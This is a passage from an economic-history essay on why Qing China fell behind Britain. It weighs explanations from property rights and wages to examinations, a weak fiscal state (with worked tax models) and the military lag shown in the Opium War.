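Robert Brenner and Christopher Isett replied to Pomeranz in 2002 that England and the Delta diverged because of who controlled the land. English tenant farmers had no secure right to their farms and had to pay the market rent or leave, so they had to specialise, enlarge their farms and cut costs. Peasants in the Delta owned their plots or had strong rights to keep them. They could feed themselves without competing on price, and they divided the land among their sons. As plots shrank, families worked longer hours for smaller returns and took up spinning and weaving to get by. The historian Philip Huang estimated that the average farm in the eighteenth century was about 125 acres in England and 1.25 acres in the Delta.

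The evidence for this is mixed. Allen found that around 1820 a day's farm work in the Delta produced about 90% as much as in England, which is hard to reconcile with centuries of stagnation under the wrong property rules. But he also found that family incomes in the Delta had been falling since 1620 as farms got smaller, much as Brenner and Isett would expect.

Allen's own explanation, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), is that British workers were expensive and British fuel was cheap. A machine that saves labour is worth buying only if the wages it saves exceed its cost. He estimated that the spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, earned its owner a return of about 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and lost money in India. On this view, Indian or Chinese craftsmen who ignored the jenny chose sensibly. Labour was far cheaper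 relative to fuel in eighteenth-century Beijing than in Newcastle, so few people in Beijing had reason to develop machines that burned coal to save labour.

Other historians have disputed the wage figures. Judy Stephenson found that London building workers took home 20–30% less than the rates in the accounts, because contractors kept a share. Jane Humphries pointed out that the spinners the jenny replaced were mostly women and children on very low pay. These objections weaken the claim that high wages prompted the inventions, but not the argument about cheap coal.

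Interest rates mattered too. *Still Room for Debate on China and the Great Divergence* (Horesh, 2023) reports rates of up to 50% a year in the Chinese countryside and rarely below 20% in towns, against about 6% in seventeenth-century England and 3% in the Dutch republic. Suppose a machine costs 100 and saves 15 a year in wages. After interest, a buyer who borrows at 6% gains 9 a year, while one who borrows at 20% loses 5. The comparison mixes different kinds of loans, and a peasant borrowing money for food in a bad year will always pay more than a merchant. Still, the difference is large enough to have deterred many Chinese buyers of machinery, regardless of the law.

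China's markets for goods look less like a weakness. If grain prices in two towns rise and fall together, merchants are probably carrying grain between them. Using this test, Carol Shiue and Wolfgang Keller found that Chinese markets in the eighteenth century were about as well connected as European ones. Later work cited by Broadberry and Zhai found that the connections weakened during the Qing. Either way, China had busy markets but no industrial revolution, so commerce alone cannot have been enough to cause one.

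### Examinations, science and clans

Song China made several of the advances that later mattered in Britain. Ironworkers widely used coke for smelting in the eleventh century, and craftsmen later used central power sources to spin yarn. The question of why these advances did not lead to an industrial revolution is known as the Needham puzzle, after Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science.

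The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1995 that people in older societies found better methods mostly by chance while farming or making things, so a country with a huge population made the most discoveries. From the seventeenth century, Europeans increasingly searched on purpose, with mathematics and controlled experiments, and a few trained people could then outdo millions of experienced ones. Lin argued that China did not make this change because its cleverest boys pursued official posts, which brought wealth and standing that no other career could match. To get a post, a candidate had to master a set of classical texts more than 400,000 characters long. Most candidates failed, and many kept trying for decades.

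In Broadberry and Zhai's counts, the number of famous scientists grew much faster in Britain than in China from the seventeenth century. Different scholars compiled the two lists, so only the trends are comparable, and counting "famous" scientists may favour the kind of science that Europeans wrote down and celebrated. The historian Benjamin Elman has shown that many Qing scholars studied mathematics and astronomy seriously, and that men who failed the examinations became doctors, teachers and printers. The examinations cannot have occupied all the country's talent, but they probably kept the rewards for technical work low.

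Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on how knowledge circulated. Toynbee Prize Foundation's *The Great Divergence and the Marketplace of Ideas* (2017) summarises his case that Europe moved from religious dogma to open competition between thinkers. They wrote to one another across borders, and a scholar in trouble with one ruler could often find a patron under another. They came to believe that knowledge should be useful, and they had craftsmen who could use it. In eighteenth-century England, 9–12% of teenage boys started a paid apprenticeship. Supporters of the restriction view use Columbus to make a similar point about rival rulers, but in Mokyr's account Chinese scholars had so little to gain from new ideas that it did not take an imperial ban to discourage them.

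In *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), Avner Greif, Mokyr and Guido Tabellini trace this difference back about a thousand years, to the groups people relied on for help. In China this was the clan, a large group of families who claimed a common male ancestor. Clans looked after the poor, settled disputes, ran schools and paid for promising boys to sit the examinations. In Europe the Church had weakened kinship ties by restricting marriage between relatives, and people who were not kin formed corporations instead, such as self-governing towns, guilds, monasteries and universities. Corporations needed written rules, elected officers and courts that treated strangers fairly. Greif and his co-authors argue that this experience later made it easier to set up companies, scientific academies and parliaments. Chinese emperors left much local government to the clans and had less need of such institutions.

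This is the most ambitious of the explanations and perhaps the hardest to test, because so much else changed over a thousand years. The salt industry of Zigong in Sichuan is an awkward case for it. The historian Madeleine Zelin has shown that clan trusts and outside investors there raised large sums for deep wells through written share contracts, so clans could evidently support big business with strangers. The explanation better accounts for why such ventures stayed fairly rare and why China had nothing quite like a self-governing university.

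### The restrictions and the start of the gap

If the gap opened around 1700, the Qing ban on maritime trade, which lasted from 1661 to 1683, came before it. The Qing then let foreign ships use several ports until 1757, when the Canton system began. The government expelled most missionaries in 1724, and most of the literary persecutions also came after 1700.

Only the maritime ban came before the gap, and the order of events does not support blaming it. Estimated incomes were higher in 1690 than in 1620, and their long fall began after the coast reopened. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per head fell by about 0.4% a year between 1690 and 1760, when the coast was mostly open, and by about 0.2% a year between 1760 and 1840, under the Canton system. About 70% of the fall between 1700 and 1840 had happened by 1750, before the Canton system.

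The restrictions may still have contributed to the gap. Population growth was pushing incomes down throughout, which may hide the effect of trade rules, whether good or bad. Foreign trade was less than 1% of Chinese output before 1800, so even a total ban would barely change these figures. Restrictions could still have done serious harm by keeping out ideas, but that harm would have appeared only later, when British factories had something worth copying. The order of events is therefore good evidence about what started the gap but poor evidence about what kept China from closing it.

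Solar's alternative dating starts the gap earlier, which would mean that the Ming ban on private sea trade, first imposed in the fourteenth century, came before it. His series gives little sign that the ban had an effect. Output per head was $637 in 1500, under the ban, and $632 in 1600, a generation after the government relaxed it in 1567.

### How much policy still matters

The state still has a role in all of these explanations. Emperors set the examinations and could have rewarded other subjects. Elman notes that by 1715 the Kangxi emperor had banned examination questions on the calendar and on omens in the sky, because both bore on the dynasty's right to rule. This ban restricted knowledge for political reasons and fits the restriction view better than the Canton system does, but it removed only a small part of a syllabus that was already mostly classics.

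England restricted trade as it grew rich. In the fourteenth century Edward III banned imports of foreign cloth and, for much of the time, taxed exports of raw wool at more than 40% of its price, while English weaving grew from a local trade into an export industry. Broadberry and Zhai think he mainly wanted money for his wars, but the taxes helped the weavers anyway. In 1721 Parliament banned the sale of most printed cottons, and some historians think this helped British cotton makers grow. These rules were meant to protect trade and revenue, so they are not a model for safety rules, but they show that a country could restrict trade a good deal and still pull ahead.

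The best test of how much the examinations mattered came when the court abolished them in 1905. In *Farewell to Confucianism* (2019), the economist Ying Bai compared prefectures that had large quotas of successful candidates with those that had small ones. After 1905, the prefectures with large quotas founded more modern firms and sent more students to Japan, which suggests that the examinations had kept ambitious people from doing either. But by then they had foreign factories and schools to copy. Bai's evidence cannot show that a different syllabus in 1700 would have produced people who could invent such things.

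## The view that the Qing state was too weak

The court ended the examinations with a single edict. Most of what a government can do to help a country catch up is harder, because schools, roads, courts and warships need money and officials who carry out orders. Some economic historians argue that the Qing had too little money and too few such officials. This contradicts David Landes's description of a state that was always interfering in private business.

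*Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng 2011) attributes the Qing state's weakness to the size of the country. China had about one civil official for every 11,250 people in 1750, while England already had one royal official for every 4,000 in the sixteenth century. The number of counties, the lowest unit of Qing government, stayed at about 1,500 while the population tripled between 1650 and 1850. In 1766, 84% of the government's silver spending went to the army and the civil administration, which left little for anything that might have made the country richer.

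### How size kept taxes low

Beijing set a land tax quota for each county and left the magistrate to divide it among the landowners. The magistrate could add a tiny amount to every bill, or demand copper coins instead of silver and set the exchange rate himself. By the late eighteenth century, county clerks commonly counted a full measure of grain as seven, eight or nine tenths of one. The emperor knew about these practices, but the cost of collecting taxes varied so much between regions that he could not easily tell a fair charge from theft. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a ruler struggles to make officials act in his interest because he cannot watch them closely. Distance made the problem worse. When the Taiping rebels captured Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to travel the 1,000 kilometres to Beijing.

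Sng's model has a ruler, his tax officials and the peasants. Each official chooses how much to take for himself on top of the legal tax. The more he takes, the more likely the ruler is to catch him, and this risk rises at an increasing rate. The peasants rebel if the legal tax and the illegal charge together exceed a certain share of their income. The ruler fears a rebellion because it could end his dynasty. An individual official worries about it much less, because he will soon move to another post and his own theft adds little to the risk. The ruler therefore has to work out how much his officials will steal and keep the legal tax below the peasants' limit by that amount.

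Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose a district produces 100 a year, its peasants rebel if they lose more than 30% of their income, and an official whom the ruler catches pays a fine of 100. In a small country, the ruler catches an official who takes a share *s* of the output with probability 10*s*². In a large empire he knows less, and the probability is only 2.5*s*². An official who takes 20% of the output thus runs a 40% risk of a fine in the small country and a 10% risk in the empire. His expected gain is what he takes minus the expected fine:

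Small country: 100*s* − 1,000*s*²
Large empire: 100*s* − 250*s*²

The first expression is largest when *s* is 5% and the second when *s* is 20%. The ruler of the small country can therefore tax at 25% but the emperor at only 10%, although the peasants pay 30% in both places.

Growth changes these sums, because a richer district offers more to steal while the fine stays the same.

| District | Output | Official takes | Ruler's tax rate | Ruler's revenue |
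|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country | 100 | 5% | 25% | 25 |
| Small country | 120 | 6% | 24% | 28.8 |
| Large empire | 50 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Large empire | 75 | 15% | 15% | 11.25 |
| Large empire | 100 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Large empire | 120 | 24% | 6% | 7.2 |

The ruler of the small country gains from growth. The emperor also gains at first, but his revenue peaks when output reaches 75 and then falls, even though people in the empire are as honest as before. The full model also includes landed families, who escape extortion because they can complain to the court. It predicts that a ruler who cannot watch his officials will employ fewer of them.

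Higher salaries and harsher punishment did not help much. If an official can extort 1,000 and runs a one-in-five risk of losing everything, he is better off honest only when his salary is above 4,000, so letting him steal costs the ruler less. Harsher punishment would drive away honest officials too, because a ruler with poor information punishes some innocent people. However, the model assumes that growth does not improve the ruler's information. Telegraphs and railways would have improved it, so by resisting railways the court probably also lost a way of watching its own officials.

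### Evidence from the tax records

If distance was the problem, the state should have been weaker far from Beijing. Sng tested this with records for Chinese prefectures around 1820. Those farther from the capital owed less land tax per head and had fewer counties for their area, even after he controlled for population density. The pattern held when he excluded prefectures more than 2,000 kilometres away, about a third of the total. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, the capitals of earlier dynasties, explained little, which suggests that the Qing had not simply inherited the pattern from an older map of counties.

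The tax result is less secure than the county result. Quotas hardly changed over time, so a prefecture whose population grew quickly would owe little per head whatever its distance from Beijing. Eighteenth-century settlers were filling up distant highlands, so population growth could explain some of the pattern. Neither test measures extortion directly.

The government's revenue over time fits the other half of the argument. Real revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then fell, while the population and the economy kept growing. The taxes of 1685 would have fed and clothed 9.6% of the population, those of 1791 4.1%, and those of 1848 2.3%. The fall began well before the rebellions and foreign wars usually blamed for it.

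The army also shrank. Guangdong province had 73,100 garrison troops in 1689 and 68,322 in 1849, although its population roughly tripled between 1766 and 1820 alone. When two British warships sailed up the Pearl River in 1834, the Daoguang emperor complained that his gun platforms were "as good as useless". Yet during the Opium War he began sending troops home to save money before the two sides had agreed on peace.

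Because Qing revenue peaked early, the whole Great Divergence is hard to explain by state weakness alone. If the Yangzi Delta began to fall behind around 1700, it did so when the Qing treasury was about as strong as it ever became. Weak government helps to explain the defeat of 1842 and may have widened the gap, but it can hardly have started it.

Nobody knows how much officials took. The historian Zhang Zhongli calculated that an average magistrate in the early nineteenth century collected about 30,000 taels a year for himself (a tael was about 37 grams of silver), on top of a salary and allowance of at most about 2,300. For 1,500 magistrates, that comes to 45 million taels a year, slightly more than the state received in tax silver. The economists Ni and Van estimated officials' illegal income to be far higher, at 22% of farm output in 1873.

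These estimates are hard to reconcile. Official revenue was only about 2% of national income, so Zhang's figures imply that magistrates took little more than another 2%. If he is closer to the truth, the average household lost perhaps 5% of its income to the state and its officials together, which doesn't seem enough to drive people to revolt. Sng's best answer is that the burden was uneven. In northern Jiangsu in the 1840s, ordinary households paid 6,000 to 16,000 copper coins for each measure of rice they owed in tax, while well-connected households paid the market price of 2,000 to 3,000.

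### A ruler who was better off not knowing

Ma and Rubin (2017), in *The Paradox of Power*, agree that Qing officials lived on illegal charges but argue that an emperor had good reasons to allow this.

An emperor could confiscate anyone's property, and in a crisis he probably would, so a high salary was worth less to an official than it seemed. Suppose an official will stay in his job only if he expects to keep an average of 100 a year, and that one year in five brings a crisis in which the emperor seizes all the income he can find. A recorded salary would have to be 125, since the official would keep it in only four years out of five. An income of 100 would be enough if the emperor could not find it. Taking the extra 25 from the peasants would make a revolt more likely, so the emperor does better to pay a low salary, demand little tax and let the official collect the rest of his income off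 the books.

The arrangement works only if the emperor cannot see officials' hidden income. Good auditors would make that income as unsafe as a salary, and officials would then have less reason to stay loyal and raise extra taxes for him when an enemy invaded. Weak administration protects officials' income in place of a promise not to take it, which nobody could have forced an emperor to keep. A king bound by law and parliament can make that promise credibly, so he can pay open salaries, and auditors help him, as they did in the British excise service after the revolution of 1688.

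A failed reform supports this account. From 1724 the Yongzheng emperor legalised surcharges that magistrates had been adding to the land tax, and assigned the money to salaries and local government. This made the money visible to the central government, which took it under the next emperor, Qianlong. Local officials went back to inventing charges. Hao and Liu (2023), in *Top-down Monitoring or Top-down Encroachment?*, compare counties affected to different degrees by a policy of central control. They conclude that the policy, meant to monitor local taxation, weakened the state's ability to raise revenue.

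The fear of confiscation was also reasonable. Suppressing the White Lotus rebellion (1796–1804) cost nearly 150 million taels, about twice the largest reserve the treasury ever held. The Qing had no government bond market, so in emergencies the court sold offices, collected taxes in advance and forced the wealthy to contribute.

However, the Yongzheng reform is also evidence against the idea that emperors chose to be weak, because this emperor tried hard to find out what his officials were taking. Ma and Rubin show that an emperor could have benefited from ignorance, but not that any emperor preferred it. In principle, we could distinguish their model from Sng's by looking at what happens when information becomes easier to get. In Sng's model, a telegraph line to every province should help the ruler collect more tax, whereas in Ma and Rubin's it could leave an unconstrained ruler worse off,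 because his officials would trust him less.

Deng's *Ultra-low Tax Regime in Imperial China, 1368-1911* (2021) gives more weight to belief. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor froze the land and poll tax, and his successors kept the freeze until 1850. Deng traces this restraint to the Confucian ideal of benevolent rule, reinforced by the memory of more than 2,000 mass rebellions in two thousand years. Sng replies that benevolence was a practical necessity. The last Ming emperors raised the land tax three times. The average burden stayed moderate, but the increases fell so heavily on the poor that they helped bring down the dynasty.

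### Japan and the Song as comparisons

Japan's Tokugawa rulers shared the Confucian ideal and fought no major wars for two centuries, yet they taxed far more heavily. On the eve of the Opium War, the Qing government collected at most about 2% of national income, while the shogunate, the shogun's own government, collected more than 15%. The shogun directly controlled only about 15% of Japan's farmland, and some 260 lords ruled most of the rest. China proper, the empire without its thinly populated borderlands, was almost 90 times the size of the shogun's lands.

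The shogun's 40 to 50 local magistrates reported directly to his cabinet. Each village owed its tax jointly, so officials seldom dealt with individual peasants. In two cases for which good records survive, gifts and bribes to officials amounted to 1% to 2% of a district's or village's output. The grain that China's public granaries held against famine fell by about 60% per head between 1751 and 1850, while the shogunate's reserves grew.

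The two percentages are not quite comparable. The Japanese one covers only the shogun's own lands, not those of the other lords. The Chinese one combines a rough guess at national income with revenue figures that come partly from court chronicles, whose compilers were not financial specialists. It leaves out unofficial charges, some of which paid for ordinary local government. Adding Zhang's estimate of these charges would bring the Chinese figure to about 5% and leave a wide gap. Adding Ni and Van's would close most of the gap in what peasants paid, but the ruler would still have received very little of the added money.

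Estimates covering a longer period raise a bigger difficulty, because they put revenue much higher under the Northern Song (960–1127) than under the Qing. *State Capacity in Imperial China* (Guan, Ma and Zhai, 2023), a preliminary draft, estimates central government revenue from 997 to 1911. For the second half of the eighteenth century it finds 7.8 grams of silver per head, roughly twice the older figure of 4 grams, though England still collected about 20 times as much. Like the earlier work, it puts Qing revenue below 2% of output, but it finds that Northern Song revenue reached as much as 16%. Song emperors also ruled a huge country without a parliament, and their messengers were no faster, so neither size nor absolute power can be enough to explain low taxes.

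Part of the answer may be what each dynasty taxed. After reforms in 1069, the Song drew nearly half of their revenue from trade and from goods such as salt and wine, while the Ming and early Qing depended mostly on land. A few salt works are easier to monitor than millions of fields. But this difference doesn't explain why the Qing didn't tax trade more heavily until after 1853.

### The Taiping war and the new taxes

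The Opium War and then the Taiping Rebellion almost emptied the treasury. In 1853 officials fighting the rebels near Yangzhou, on the lower Yangzi, introduced the lijin, a 1% tax on the value of goods in transit that was meant to be temporary. In 1855 the court allowed every governor to levy it, and by 1862 only a few remote regions were without it. A British sympathiser of the rebels counted 15 checkpoints within 30 miles. Deng reports an estimate that the tax raised about 100 million taels between 1853 and 1864, or roughly 9 million a year. That is more than a fifth of the state's annual silver revenue before the war. A new Maritime Customs service raised additional revenue from duties on foreign trade.

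The governors used this money to pay for their armies. They sent Beijing a fixed sum each year and kept the rest. In Sng's terms, each governor had become the ruler of a smaller country, who could watch his officials more closely and keep whatever he saved. After the war, governors in the affected provinces cut what peasants paid without reducing the government's income, as one would expect from the model.

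The case against the weak-state view rests on these changes. Sng reports that the historian Stephen Halsey argued in a 2007 dissertation that the state's power to raise revenue grew significantly after 1850, when provincial leaders took over from the court in starting reforms. Sng agrees, and thinks the dynasty would not otherwise have survived into the twentieth century. Guan and colleagues find that revenue per head rose by about a quarter, from 5.5 grams of silver in 1800–49 to 6.8 grams in 1850–99. The share of revenue from sources other than land also rose almost to its Song level.

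Halsey is convincing about the direction of change and shows that a serious enough threat could make even this state collect more revenue. But the growth was small beside England's 344 grams per head, and Ma and Rubin find that the central government's spending barely rose after inflation. Much of the new strength also belonged to the provinces, so funding for arsenals and fleets depended on local priorities. In 1911 the court's plan to nationalise railways deepened its quarrel with the provinces, and most of them seceded later that year.

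### What such a thin state could regulate

Testing a technology, licensing it or limiting its release takes officials who understand it, can inspect it and will report honestly. The Qing state could not reliably measure fields. It never carried out a national land survey, partly because local officials had used small surveys early in the dynasty to extort fees.

A closer parallel with safety regulation comes from the middle Yangzi, where eighteenth-century settlers turned so much riverside land into fields that they narrowed the channels and made floods more likely. The government understood the danger and banned further reclamation, but it had too few people there to enforce the ban.

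Blunt orders take fewer officials to enforce than detailed rules. A government with few inspectors can confine European traders to one port much more easily than it can check cargoes at twenty. When lawsuits swamped its courts, the Qing outlawed the specialists who helped people write them, while the number of magistrates barely grew. Such orders make the state look like a heavy regulator, but in many cases they were probably a substitute for the regulation that a better-staffed government would have tried.

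Supporters of the restriction view can answer that a weak state may still do a lot of harm to innovators. An unsupervised official can use any rule to demand a bribe, and a merchant who needs his permission to build a mill cannot know how large the bribe will be. This harm was real, and it may have stopped many ventures that left no record. But the court could not control these officials, so repealing edicts in Beijing would not have changed how they behaved. China also had very light taxes and very few officials. If a small government were enough to keep a country ahead in technology, Qing China should have stayed ahead.

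## The view that long peace caused the military lag

The Qing government was poor even in its best years, yet its armies won most of their big wars before the 1760s. The economic historian Peer Vries (2017) points out in *The Age of Gunpowder* that weak finances mattered little until the dynasty met a strong opponent. Some historians go further and argue that the lack of a strong opponent caused the military lag. European states kept fighting one another and had to improve their weapons to survive, while for about eighty years nobody near China could threaten the dynasty. This explanation does not depend on a ban on trade or technology, but it accounts only for the military lag and not the economic one.

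### From parity to lag

Tonio Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that Chinese weapons improved when wars were frequent and stagnated when they were not. He told China Focus that the early Ming army had more gunners than Europe had soldiers. Around 1450 the Ming entered a calmer period and innovation slowed, just as Europeans began a long series of wars among themselves and made their guns lighter and longer. Europe's lead lasted until the Chinese fought the Portuguese in the 1520s and caught up. Rebellions and foreign wars returned in the late sixteenth century, and Chinese metalworkers copied European guns and improved some of the designs.

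Andrade thinks Chinese and European forces were roughly equal in the seventeenth century, citing battles between them. In 1661 about 240 Dutch musketeers on Taiwan attacked the army of Zheng Chenggong, a Ming loyalist. Their captain expected the Chinese to run at the first volley, but they stood their ground and killed about half of his men. The Dutch surrendered their main fort the next year. Chinese soldiers had practised firing in volleys for centuries, first with other weapons and then with muskets. Andrade concedes that the Dutch were better at sailing against the wind, and that Dutch and Russian forts were better designed.

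Vries doubts that these battles support a general claim of parity. He calls them skirmishes because none involved more than a couple of hundred Europeans. The Europeans were outnumbered in all but one of the four, and Korean musketeers played a central part in two of the victories. He also notes that from the seventeenth century military techniques passed only from Europe to China. The battles show that Europeans could not dominate Chinese armies on land, but not how a Qing army would have fared against France's main army.

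The muskets are another reason to doubt the parity. By about 1700 the leading European armies had switched from the matchlock, which a soldier fired with a smouldering cord, to the flintlock, which made its own spark and was quicker to load. Qing soldiers still carried matchlocks in 1840. In muskets, at least, the lag began about half a century before Andrade's long peace.

The long peace followed the Qing destruction of the Zunghars, a Mongol people of the western steppe, in the 1750s. Andrade calls the decades from then until 1839 the "Great Qing Peace". He accepts that the Qing kept invading their neighbours, but says no enemy inside or outside the empire could have overthrown them. The court therefore had little reason to pay the high cost of developing new kinds of musket and cannon. Andrade concludes that very successful countries may in the long run become vulnerable to rivals from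 regions where war is more common.

European gunnery was meanwhile becoming an experimental science. In 1742 the English mathematician Benjamin Robins published a way to measure the speed of a musket ball. He fired the ball into a heavy hanging block of wood and measured how far the block swung. If the block weighs 1,000 times as much as the ball, a ball moving at 500 metres a second sets it moving at about half a metre a second, which is slow enough to measure. Robins found that air slowed fast shot far more than gunners had supposed, which meant that much of the powder in a large charge was wasted.

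Gun-makers could therefore build lighter guns that fired heavy shot with less powder. The Carron ironworks in Scotland made a naval gun of this kind, the carronade, which the Royal Navy adopted in 1779. New machines also bored barrels out of solid metal, which left a smaller gap around the ball and made the shot more accurate. The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars (1792–1815) then gave European armies two decades of practice with the new weapons and the drill that went with them.

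### Hoffman's tournament

The economic historian Philip Hoffman built a more general theory in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). He treats war between two rulers as a tournament for a prize *P*, such as territory or glory. To take part, a ruler must first pay a fixed cost *b* for an army and the tax system behind it. He then chooses how much force *z* to raise, and each unit costs him *c*. This cost includes the political trouble of collecting taxes, so it is high for a ruler whose subjects resist them. His chance of winning is his share of the total force, which makes the first ruler's expected gain:

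*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*

Each ruler adds force until another unit would cost more than it adds to his expected winnings. Together, the two rulers raise *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂) units.

Suppose the prize is 100, the fixed cost is 10 and each unit of force costs either ruler 1. Each raises 25 units and wins half the time, so his expected gain is 50 − 25 − 10 = 15 and he is willing to fight.

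Now suppose the second ruler has a much smaller country and pays 4 per unit of force. If both fought, he would raise 4 units against his rival's 16 and win one time in five. His expected gain would be 20 − 16 − 10 = −6, so he does not fight. The stronger ruler takes the prize without a fight and has no reason to raise more force.

In the model, weapons improve because armies learn by fighting and preparing to fight. Each unit of force is like one random draw from a pool of possible improvements, and the best draw becomes the starting point for the next war. The two equal rulers make 50 draws between them, while the unequal pair make none. Existing knowledge limits how good a draw can be, so learning slows unless science or experience elsewhere raises the limit.

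Hoffman concludes that gunpowder weapons will keep improving only if rulers fight often, spend heavily, rely on guns more than on older weapons, and can easily copy one another's improvements. Western Europe met all four conditions for centuries. He estimates that a French infantryman's effective rate of fire rose about sixfold between 1600 and 1750.

China fought often. Hoffman counts it at war for more than half the years between 1500 and 1799, about as often as France or England, but almost always against nomads. Early guns were not much use against horsemen who could ride away from them, so emperors did better to spend on cavalry and supplies. China's settled neighbours were too small to compete for long. China's rulers also spent little for the size of the country, and the troubles with tax officials that Sng describes would count in Hoffman's model as a high cost per unit of force.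 Of the model's conditions, China came closest to meeting the one about copying, since Jesuit missionaries cast cannon for both the Ming and the Qing, but the best gun-makers were far away in Europe.

Hoffman's account fits the flintlock better than Andrade's does, because the conditions he lists were missing in China long before 1760. It fits less well in the late Ming, when Chinese armies quickly adopted European designs and fought several enemies who used guns.

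### The First Opium War

The lag became visible in 1840, when Britain sent a fleet and about 4,000 soldiers to China after the court's campaign against opium. The British blockaded Guangzhou, took the island of Zhoushan, and attacked a series of ports up the coast over the next two years.

The most famous British ship was the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that John Laird's yard in Birkenhead built in 1839 for the East India Company. It did not depend on the wind, and it drew less than two metres of water, so it could enter rivers and shallow channels that large warships could not. Its two heaviest guns turned on pivots. On 7 January 1841, near the mouth of the Pearl River, one of its rockets hit a war junk and set off the junk's gunpowder, blowing it up with everyone on board. The British destroyed ten other junks that day.

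In May 1841 the *Nemesis* fought near Guangzhou, where the Chinese sent burning boats against the British ships. The Victorian Web credits her speed, steering and pivot guns with defeating both the fire-boats and the batteries on shore. Her captain also found a safe landing place for the troops who attacked the city. In another action, according to the same account, every round she fired at a fort hit its target while the Chinese gunners missed. That is probably an exaggeration, but the British did fire more accurately. Many Chinese fort guns sat in fixed mounts and pointed at the middle of the channel, so British ships could anchor to one side and take their time firing. When the British took the main forts below Guangzhou in February 1841, they had five men wounded and none killed.

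The British infantry had a similar advantage. The Chinese historian Mao Haijian estimated that a Qing matchlock had a range of about 100 metres and fired one or two shots a minute, while British muskets reached 200 to 300 metres and fired two to four. Most British and Indian troops still carried flintlocks, which failed in the wet. At the end of May 1841, a thunderstorm near Guangzhou soaked the muskets of a company of the 37th Madras regiment, and villagers with spears surrounded the soldiers. Marines armed with percussion muskets rescued them. These new muskets fired by striking a small explosive cap, so they worked in the rain.

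An 1847 report to the British government, cited by MIT Visualizing Cultures, gave British combat losses as 69 killed and 451 wounded. It estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000, or about 35 to 38 for each British casualty. The Chinese figure is a guess by the winning side. The British figures leave out disease, which did British forces far more harm than the enemy did. At one point 1,100 men were in hospital, and only 50 of the 560 men in the 37th Madras were fit for duty.

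About half of the British combat deaths came on 21 July 1842 at Zhenjiang, where, according to the National Army Museum, the attackers lost 34 dead and 107 wounded. The garrison of bannermen, the dynasty's hereditary soldiers, fought on in the streets. Their commander had his house set on fire and died in it. Zhenjiang stood where the Grand Canal, which carried tax grain to Beijing, met the Yangzi. Once the British held the city and had a fleet on its way to Nanjing, the court agreed to terms within weeks.

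Weapons explain only part of the defeat. The Qing army had perhaps 800,000 men on paper, but they were scattered across the empire in small garrisons, and the British could choose where to land. Even so, the defenders' bravery at Zhenjiang suggests that better guns and better-prepared forts would have made the war much harder for Britain.

### Copying guns and ships in the 1840s

Chinese officials and merchants began to copy British weapons before the war was over. Gong Zhenlin, an official in Zhejiang province, saw a British steamer in 1840 and designed warships with paddle wheels that men turned by hand. The British met several of them near Shanghai in June 1842. Gong also worked out how to cast cannon in reusable iron moulds instead of clay ones, which took weeks to dry. Ding Gongchen, a merchant who had travelled abroad, built a small working steam engine and published an illustrated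 manual on making and aiming artillery. Another official, Ding Shoucun, made explosive caps for percussion guns. In Guangzhou the merchant Pan Shicheng paid for a Western-style warship and hired an American officer to make sea mines. The scholar Wei Yuan gathered much of this work into a large book about foreign countries, in which he urged China to control foreigners by learning their best techniques.

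Few of these projects lasted long after the war. The Daoguang emperor bears some of the blame. In late 1842 officials in Guangzhou reported that locally built steamers did not work well, and raised the possibility of hiring foreign craftsmen from Macau. He told them not to hire foreigners or buy steamers. The next year the diplomat Qiying sent him some percussion guns. He admired them but thought any attempt to copy them would fail.

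The Qing government was also short of money. It owed Britain an indemnity of 21 million silver dollars, and an 1843 audit found more than 9 million taels missing from the treasury vault. Elisabeth Kaske's *Austerity in times of war* (2018) traces the shortage to the aftermath of the White Lotus rebellion. The Jiaqing emperor responded to the cost of that war by tightening control over spending, because he and many officials regarded the fixed tax quotas as sacred. In Europe, expensive wars usually led governments to raise more revenue.

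The inventors had no permanent arsenal or regular budget, so their work depended on a patron's interest, which faded once the fighting stopped. Steady official backing came only with the Self-Strengthening Movement in 1861.

The emperor's refusal to hire foreigners is good evidence for the restriction view, since he turned down a technology that his own officials wanted. However, he declined to pay for steamers but did not outlaw them. The refusal is also hard to reconcile with the view that a foreign threat brings innovation, because British warships had just sailed up the Yangzi. It fits Hoffman's model if the emperor thought Britain wanted trade and a few ports, which made the stakes lower than in a war for the throne.

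### Whether there was a long peace

The British military historian Jeremy Black (2016), reviewing *The Gunpowder Age*, objects that the long peace included a lot of war. The Qing invaded Burma repeatedly from 1765, and in one campaign most of an elite force died and its general, Mingrui, killed himself. The Second Jinchuan War, in a border region of Sichuan, took more than 200,000 troops and lasted until 1776. The Qing failed in Vietnam in 1788–89, invaded Nepal in 1791, and faced several revolts. The court deployed over 117,000 regular soldiers and hundreds of thousands of militia to suppress the White Lotus rebellion.

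Black puts the cost of the Jinchuan war at over 60 million taels. *Military Expenditures and their Economic Impact in Qing China*, a project report published by the German Research Foundation, puts it at 53 million. It also finds that the Qianlong emperor did not spend more on war, on average, than the emperors before or after him. On either figure, the Qing were spending heavily on war during the long peace Andrade describes.

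Andrade reasonably answers that none of these enemies could have conquered China. The cause would then be better described as a long period without a dangerous rival than as a "long peace". His answer also weakens his evidence, because deciding which enemies were dangerous takes more judgment than counting wars.

Vries's version of the objection is harder to answer. He lists the failures in Burma and Vietnam, and adds that in 1809–10 the government had to ask the British and Portuguese for help against pirates in the South China Sea. Yet between the 1760s and the 1840s the court did hardly anything to modernise its forces, and military spending fell in the first half of the nineteenth century. Lack of money was part of the reason, but Vries also blames "negligence, arrogance, and unwillingness". If he is right, the Qing government failed because it ignored plenty of warnings, and a more threatening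 neighbour might not have changed that.

Black also argues that if competition produced military progress, Central Asia should have had some of the world's most advanced armies. Hoffman's conditions largely explain why it didn't, since Central Asian rulers were mostly poor and fought on horseback. Rivalry explains little about military progress where rulers lack money or a reason to use guns.

### Rivalry, science and industry

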